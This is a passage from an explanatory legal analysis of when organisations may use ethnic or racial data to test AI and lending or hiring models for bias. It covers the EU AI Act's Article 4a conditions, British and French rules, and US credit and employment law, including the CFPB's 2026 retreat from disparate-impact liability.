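| Who wants to use the data? | Article 10(5), 2024 | Commission proposal, 2025 | Article 4a, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | If strictly necessary | If necessary | If strictly necessary |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | No | If necessary and proportionate | If strictly necessary |
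| Provider or deployer of another system or model | No | If necessary and proportionate | If strictly necessary |

For the two groups in the lower rows, Article 4a(2) also requires the suspected bias to be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This only partly meets the regulators' request, because it doesn't specify how serious the harm must be. Breeze could now use ethnic data to look for bias if it met the other conditions.

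Article 4a(2) states that it creates no duty to look for bias. Article 10(2) does impose that duty on providers of high-risk systems, but the Omnibus postponed it to December 2027 for most such systems and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Until then, the Act allows these providers to use sensitive data to test for bias but does not require them to test.

### The conditions

Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

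1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. Technical limits restrict reuse, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
3. Only authorised people can see the data. They have a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
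5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. Van Bekkum notes that a company needs a sample of real records to make realistic synthetic ones, so even this alternative may depend on the exception.

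The "strictly necessary" test comes from the Court of Justice's privacy rulings, which require the least intrusive measure that works. As van Bekkum reads the test, a company must specify which bias it is looking for and use a sample if that would be enough. Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants and approves about 30% of them. With the ethnicity of 1,000 people in each of two groups, it could measure the gap in approval rates to within about 4 percentage points, so collecting every applicant's ethnicity would be hard to justify. But if one group makes up 2% of applicants, the lender would have to ask roughly 50,000 people at random to find 1,000 members. The test may therefore allow very broad collection for small groups.

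Meeting the conditions lifts the Article 9 ban, but the organisation also needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR, as it would for any personal data. Van Bekkum thought the most plausible ground for Article 10(5) was a legal obligation, the duty to examine datasets for bias. That ground doesn't help organisations that rely on Article 4a(2), which creates no duty, or providers whose duty has not started yet. Many private companies will probably have to rely on their "legitimate interests" instead. People can object to processing based on legitimate interests, and if many do, the sample may no longer be representative.

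The permission covers only AI systems. Van Bekkum notes that simple rule-based software may fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system, so a fixed points formula like the one the Dutch student finance agency used might not qualify. Decisions that people make without AI would not qualify either, so a city might be able to use ethnic data to test its model but not to test the caseworkers whom the model would replace.

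Article 4a also leaves discrimination law unchanged. A lender may use ethnicity to find a bias and retrain its model, but it risks direct discrimination if the model then uses each applicant's ethnicity to make decisions.

### Deleting the data and checking again

The fifth condition suits a single test better than continued monitoring. Amsterdam corrected its model on old cases, but a new bias appeared when the city piloted it on new applicants. If the city had been using ethnicity data under Article 4a, it would have had to delete the data after the first correction and collect more for the pilot.

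Legislators seem to have intended this. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act allowed "bias monitoring, detection and correction", but the final version dropped monitoring. Van Bekkum thinks the aim was to stop companies from processing sensitive data continuously throughout a system's life.

Article 4a still refers only to detection and correction, but it now lets deployers look for bias in systems already in use. It specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, where bias may take time to appear. The most natural reading is that an organisation can repeat its audits if it justifies each one and deletes the individual records afterwards. It could keep anonymous totals for comparison, but not the records it would need to compensate people.

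The condition is also unclear about an audit that finds no bias. There is nothing to correct, so only the end of the retention period triggers deletion. The organisation sets that period itself, although the GDPR forbids keeping the data longer than needed.

### Can an outside auditor see the data?

The fourth condition protects people against the spread of their data, but it may also keep independent auditors from seeing that data. Article 4a doesn't define "other parties". The GDPR's definition of a "third party" excludes a contractor that processes data on an organisation's behalf, so a company could argue that an auditor it hires is not one of these other parties. That argument would be much weaker for a journalist or university researcher.

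An audit can still go ahead if the individual records stay with the body that holds them. Amsterdam ran tests for journalists and gave them only totals, and the Dutch statistics office did the same in the student finance audit. Van Bekkum thinks providers may also receive anonymised data from bodies that lawfully hold them, such as statistics offices. Secure computation is harder to classify because the organisation sends another party data derived from people's answers, although that party can't read the answers.

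An employer, for example, can now collect applicants' ethnicity to test a hiring tool, but the same condition bars it from passing the records to the tool's vendor, which may be the only one able to fix the model. The employer could report the size of the gap between groups, but that might not be enough for the vendor to find the cause.

### The critics

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital and human rights groups including Amnesty International and Access Now, urged the European Parliament to reject the Omnibus, arguing that Article 4a risks making sensitive data a normal part of AI development. It also warned that advanced AI tools can easily re-identify people in pseudonymised data. This is a good reason not to rely on pseudonymisation alone, though Article 4a requires other protections too.

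EDRi also objects that most of the AI Act's requirements don't apply to systems outside the high-risk category, which makes misuse of the data harder to detect. Data protection regulators can still enforce the GDPR against the companies that run these systems. But Article 4a only requires a company to record its reasons, not to notify a regulator before it starts, so misuse could go unnoticed until somebody complains.

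The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) agrees that developers must find and correct bias, but objects that the Omnibus makes sensitive data easier to use instead of placing stronger duties on the companies that build and use AI. This criticism fits Article 4a(2) well, because a company that would rather not know whether its tool disadvantages disabled people can choose not to use the permission, unless another law requires it to check.

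Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* describes a separate GDPR proposal in the Commission's package, which would allow some sensitive data to remain in AI systems where removing them is not feasible. This would matter most for models trained on text and images, where details of people's religion or health can appear anywhere. EDRi fears that the two changes together would make the use of such data routine. The two changes serve different purposes, though, since Article 4a covers data that an organisation needs to find bias and the GDPR proposal covers data that it can't practically remove.

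### Britain

After leaving the EU, Britain kept the GDPR's ban on processing special category data, along with an exception for equality monitoring that Parliament had already passed. The exception, in Schedule 1 of the Data Protection Act 2018, covers data on racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, health and sexual orientation. The processing must be necessary to identify or "keep under review" whether different groups have equal opportunity or treatment, and its aim must be to promote or maintain that equality.

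This is broader than Article 4a. It covers decisions made by people as well as by AI, so an employer can compare its software with its recruiters. It also clearly allows continued monitoring. It does not specifically bar sharing data with an auditor, although the general rules on security and fairness still apply.

An organisation can't rely on this provision to make decisions about a particular person, which would rule out using the data to apply group-specific thresholds. The processing must not be likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. If someone gives written notice that they don't want their data used, the organisation must stop within a reasonable time.

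The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, applies the exception to AI in its guidance on AI and data protection. In one example, an employer's CV-scoring system doesn't use religion but may rely on proxies for it, such as previous occupations. The employer asks a sample of applicants about their religion and checks whether the system treats some groups worse.

The regulator is less favourable to inferring sensitive attributes. When it audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools in 2024, it found that some inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their applications or names. It concluded that these inferences were not accurate enough to monitor bias effectively, and that suppliers often made them without a lawful basis.

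British law thus permits audits fairly generously, but the wider rules on AI are weaker. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called the law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee heard about harms including the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. It urged the government to introduce an AI bill and create a new regulator.

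The Joint Committee on Human Rights also found that large technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. This limits what equality monitoring can achieve, because an employer may lawfully discover that a hiring tool disadvantages Muslim applicants but have no power to change it.

### France

The French constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. In 2007 the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, ruled that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. Researchers therefore usually rely on data such as people's nationality, their birthplace and their parents' birthplaces. These data can reveal discrimination against immigrants and their children, but they miss later generations, as did the categories in the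 Dutch student finance audit.

Article 4a doesn't clearly change the French position. It allows organisations to process special category data but doesn't oblige them to, and it doesn't specify how it interacts with national constitutional limits. A French lender that recorded applicants' race to test its model would take a legal risk that a British lender would not.

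## What does United States law allow?

United States law has different rules for collecting data on race, using it in audits and using it in predictions. Mortgage lenders must ask for applicants' race and sex, most other lenders generally may not, and employers routinely do. A lender or employer that lets an applicant's race affect a prediction risks breaking discrimination law. The law is less settled on practices that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group. Since July 2026, the main federal credit regulation has stated that the law it implements does not prohibit such practices.

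### Two rules for lenders

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination based on sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). A lender may therefore reject someone for having too little income, but not for receiving welfare payments.

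The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies the Act through Regulation B, which generally bars lenders from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. An auditor of car loans or credit cards can see the lender's inputs and decisions but has to estimate applicants' race from names and addresses.

Mortgage lenders, by contrast, must ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex and report the answers with the outcome of each application. Applicants may decline to answer, but if they apply in person, the lender must record what it can infer from their appearance or surname. The public data leaves out credit scores, so outsiders can measure a gap in approval rates more easily than they can explain it.

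Other lenders may ask about race for a self-test, a study designed to check whether they comply with the Act. They have to tell applicants that answering is voluntary and that the law forbids lenders to hold an answer or a refusal against them. In 1996, Congress encouraged self-tests by letting lenders who correct any likely violation keep the results from regulators and plaintiffs. This protection covers tests that produce new information, such as surveys of applicants or visits by testers posing as borrowers, but not an analysis that relies only on the lender's existing files.

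### Small-business loans

In 2010 Congress ordered lenders to collect similar data on small-business loans, but they have not yet started. The CFPB's first detailed rule, issued in 2023, covered lenders that made at least 100 such loans a year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB final rule narrows small business lending data collection requirements*. In 2026 the agency replaced it with a narrower rule that requires lenders to start collecting data on 1 January 2028. The first reports are due by 1 June 2029, according to the National Law Review.

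The new rule no longer requires lenders to report loan prices, reasons for refusal or detailed racial subcategories, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. The table shows what a regulator can see under each system.

| Type of loan | Race and sex | Approved or refused | Reason for refusal | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
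| Small business, 2023 rule (replaced) | Yes, with subcategories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small business, 2026 rule (from 2028) | Yes, without subcategories | Yes | No | No |
| Car loan or credit card | Generally no | Only from the lender's files | Only from the lender's files | Only from the lender's files |

If a lender approves 60% of Black business owners and 60% of white ones but charges the Black owners two percentage points more, the 2026 data will show no gap because they leave out prices. Steptoe's *CFPB substantially scales back Section 1071 small business lending rule* notes that removing prices and reasons for refusal reduces lenders' legal exposure. The rule still keeps a firewall between the people who decide on a loan and the applicant's demographic answers, similar to the separate file an unaware lender could keep for audits.

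### Why using race as an input is risky

Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 on employment, bans both disparate treatment and unjustified disparate impact. To prove disparate treatment, a worker has to show that the employer acted because of a protected attribute. According to Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the worker can do this by showing either that race was a motivating factor in the decision or that the result would have been different without it.

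An aware model can make the second kind of proof easy, because anyone with access to it can change the applicant's race and see whether the result changes. If an employer used the aware model from the college entrance-test example, someone from group A who lost a place could show that the model would have selected a member of group B with the same score.

Better predictions are generally no defence against a claim of discrimination. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a Los Angeles city department could not make female employees pay more into their pensions than men, even though women live longer on average. The argument for models that use sensitive attributes rests largely on similar differences between group averages.

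Credit law is more flexible about age, which lenders may use in a statistically sound scoring system. Until July 2026, for-profit lenders could also use race or sex to decide who was eligible for a special credit programme, if the programme served people who would probably have been refused ordinary credit or offered worse terms. The CFPB's new rule bars them from using race, colour, national origin or sex in this way.

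### Is every race-conscious step discrimination?

Kim argues that many race-conscious corrections to models don't discriminate against anyone, so they need no special defence. She disagrees both with some researchers, who assume that the law forbids any consideration of race, and with several legal scholars, who defend such corrections as a form of affirmative action.

The affirmative-action defence is hard to establish. In the leading case, *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), 1.83% of a plant's skilled craftworkers were Black, compared with 39% of the local labour force. The employer reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers until the two shares roughly matched. The Supreme Court allowed the plan because it was temporary, aimed to undo segregation and did not unnecessarily harm white workers.

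Kim contrasts this with *Duffy v. Wolle*, in which an employer advertised a job nationally to attract more diverse candidates and then hired a woman. A man who had wanted the job sued and lost. The appeals court found no evidence that the employer had considered anything except qualifications, and held that facing more competitors was not a harm the law recognises.

Kim applies this reasoning to models. Developers have to choose a label, a dataset and a type of model, and even a different random sample of the same data can change who gets selected. There is no single correct model, so an applicant rejected by a corrected model can't easily show that he was entitled to the original model's decision. Kim concludes that improving the data or redefining the label is not disparate treatment. She accepts that other corrections are probably unlawful, and that the law is unclear on some that use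 race when making predictions.

The legal risk therefore depends on how an organisation uses race.

| Use of race | Can an applicant's own race change the result? | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Audit a finished model | No | Low, if the organisation may collect race |
| Choose between unaware models by their effects | No, but race influences which formula everyone faces | Disputed |
| Use race as an input or set group thresholds | Yes | High, and federal law bans separate cut-offs on employment tests |

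A disparate learning process, which uses race only in training, is one of the disputed cases. The resulting formula does not use an applicant's race, but the designers chose it partly for its racial effects.

Under a stricter reading of the law, those reasons matter. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court called this disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Every candidate had taken the same exam, just as an unaware model applies the same formula to every applicant. Kim's argument is easier to reconcile with this ruling if a developer compares models before using any of them, since no applicant has yet earned a result.

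In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions. The CFPB cites the case to argue that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection applies equally to people of every race, and that the government should not push lenders to balance outcomes by race. Critics told the agency that the case concerned admissions, not disparate impact, and that approving one borrower need not mean refusing another. The ruling came after Kim's article and makes affirmative action harder to defend, so her claim that many corrections don't need to be justified as affirmative action is now more important.

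### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

The choice between models matters in disparate impact cases, which usually have three steps. First, the person suing must show that a neutral practice burdens one group more than others. The organisation must then show that the practice serves a legitimate need. Even if it does, the organisation can still lose if another practice, known as a less discriminatory alternative, would serve that need equally well, with a smaller gap between groups.

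Suppose a lender trains many unaware models with different inputs and settings, then uses a separate file on race to compare each model's approval rates by race. The table shows three invented results.

| Model | Correct predictions | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved | Group 2's rate as a share of Group 1's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0% | 70% | 42% | 60% |
| B | 89.9% | 68% | 54% | 79% |
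| C | 86.0% | 65% | 62% | 95% |

Model B looks like a less discriminatory alternative to model A, because it is almost as accurate and has a much smaller gap. The lender could argue that model C serves its needs less well. The law doesn't specify how much accuracy a lender must give up. Experiments on equally accurate models suggest that alternatives like B often exist, though finding them requires a search.

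Kim's argument that there is no correct model is strongest when the choice is between models like A and B. If a new sample of data could have made B more accurate than A, an applicant whom only A would have approved has a weak claim to approval. The claim is stronger if the lender had a written policy of using the most accurate model and departed from it because of race. A lender could reduce the risk of such a claim by deciding beforehand to compare approval rates as well as accuracy, although a court that took the stricter view might object to that policy too.

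It also matters who has to find the alternative. An outsider who sues a lender usually has neither its data nor its model, so they can't easily search for model B. If the lender has to prove that no such alternative exists, it must do the search, which requires applicants' race or a good estimate of it.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". That November, the CFPB proposed removing this liability from Regulation B and received about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed the change. It published the final rule unchanged on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according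 to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

Regulation B had recognised these claims since 1977 under the name "effects test". The new version still bans neutral criteria that act as proxies for race, but only if a lender designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of race. A lender that picks postcodes to avoid Black applicants still breaks the rule, but one whose model learns to use the same postcodes automatically generally doesn't, unless someone can prove intent. The new rule therefore restricts unaware models much less, including those that reconstruct race from other inputs.

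The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which makes it unlawful to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race and other attributes. Other discrimination laws also mention effects. For example, the Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Supreme Court relied on those words in 2015 when it ruled that the act covers disparate impact. The CFPB found no similar wording in the credit law.

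The agency also argued that lenders worried about liability might consider race when they design their policies, which the Act is meant to prevent, or might avoid new methods that could widen access to credit. It added that the threat of disparate-impact claims could discourage lenders from using AI models for this purpose.

### The objections

Critics pointed out that the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgages doesn't mention effects either, yet the Supreme Court ruled in the same 2015 case that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replied that this section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. The credit law has no such exemption. But the Court also relied on how it had read similar wording in an earlier case, so the missing exemption doesn't settle how the Court would read the credit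 law.

The critics also cited a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts and agencies could look at "the effects of a creditor's practices". They noted that the Act requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answered that the wording of a law outweighs a committee report, and that the damages clause may refer to different degrees of intent.

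The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Act covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts had found that it does, although the Supreme Court vacated one of those rulings on other grounds. Two more courts had assumed that it does without deciding the question.

Many commenters also said that intent is especially hard to prove when a lender uses an automated model. The CFPB answered that Congress had chosen not to cover unintended effects. That follows if the CFPB reads the Act correctly, but it doesn't make intent any easier to prove.

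### Lawsuits and the Fair Housing Act

On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued the CFPB in federal court to overturn the changes. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls it the second challenge to the rule.

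Courts don't have to accept the CFPB's reading of the law. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what a law means. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency.

The rule also leaves the Fair Housing Act unchanged. Federal agencies can stop bringing disparate-impact cases under that law, but they can't overrule the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, and private plaintiffs can still sue. A mortgage lender therefore remains liable for unjustified unequal effects, while a car lender is not liable if the CFPB's reading of the law is right. Regulators also have the best data on race for mortgages. For most other consumer loans, federal law now provides little information about unequal effects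 and, on the CFPB's reading, no remedy for unintended ones.

### States and cities

Some states are moving in the opposite direction. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026 saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care.

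New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025. It covers employment, housing and home lending, among other areas, and state officials have said that its provisions on automated decisions apply to lenders. They have also said that the rule covers minimum income requirements. A lender could therefore have to justify its use of income, although income is not a protected attribute.

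On 3 September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association says that in housing and home lending, the rule makes a business prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. It also says that a person suing can rely on national or census figures and need not show that a gap is statistically meaningful. If the association is right, a lender with few applicants from some groups might have to defend a gap that arose by chance.

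The association argues that the safest way to comply would be to make race-conscious choices, and that federal law forbids them. The law clearly forbids approving applicants by race, but it is less clear whether it forbids race-conscious choices between unaware models. No judge had ruled on the claims when Romero reported the suit.

New York City requires employers to audit automated tools that screen job candidates, even if no one has sued. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an independent auditor must test the tool every year, and the employer must publish a comparison of selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum result, so an employer can keep using a tool with a large gap in selection rates between groups, though the published figures could help someone bring a discrimination claim.

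Colorado passed a law in 2021 that bars insurers from using outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other attributes. A 2023 draft rule under that law would have made life insurers estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses to test for unequal results. The state's broader AI Act, passed in 2024, covered important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Lawmakers postponed it in 2025, before its requirements took effect.

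### What reason remains to collect the data?

Kim notes that the risk of disparate-impact liability gives employers a reason to reduce biased outcomes. Without that risk, a lender may prefer not to know whether its model produces a racial gap. If it measures a gap and keeps the model, a plaintiff could cite its knowledge as evidence of intent. If it switches models because of the gap, a rejected applicant could accuse it of disparate treatment. A lender that never collects race avoids both problems, so the law can encourage this form of unawareness even though it makes bias hardest to find.

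One trade group told the CFPB that lenders already have every incentive to find creditworthy borrowers. Profit does give lenders a reason to look for people their models wrongly reject. Rouzer cites an estimate that financial institutions would earn $2 billion more a year if Black customers had the same access to financial products as white customers. But profit gives a lender no reason to replace model A with model B if both are equally profitable.

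Lenders that operate in several states, or that also offer mortgages, still have legal reasons to test their models. One anonymous commenter expected banks to keep their compliance programmes largely unchanged because states and private plaintiffs can still sue. Lenders that offer only car loans or only credit cards in states without strong rules have much less reason to test.

Several lenders' representatives asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using estimates of race to check their results. The agency declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over other laws. Its new reading of the Act may also affect the exception for self-tests, which must check compliance with the Act. If the Act covers only intentional discrimination, a lender that asks about race solely to measure unintended effects may no longer qualify. The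 lender could argue that a large gap might be a sign of intentional discrimination, but relying on that argument would be risky.

Because collection is mandatory, regulators will keep receiving mortgage data regardless of lenders' incentives, and they should start receiving small-business data in 2029. But the CFPB has put off deciding how much of the small-business data to publish, according to the National Law Review, so outside researchers may not be able to check those loans.
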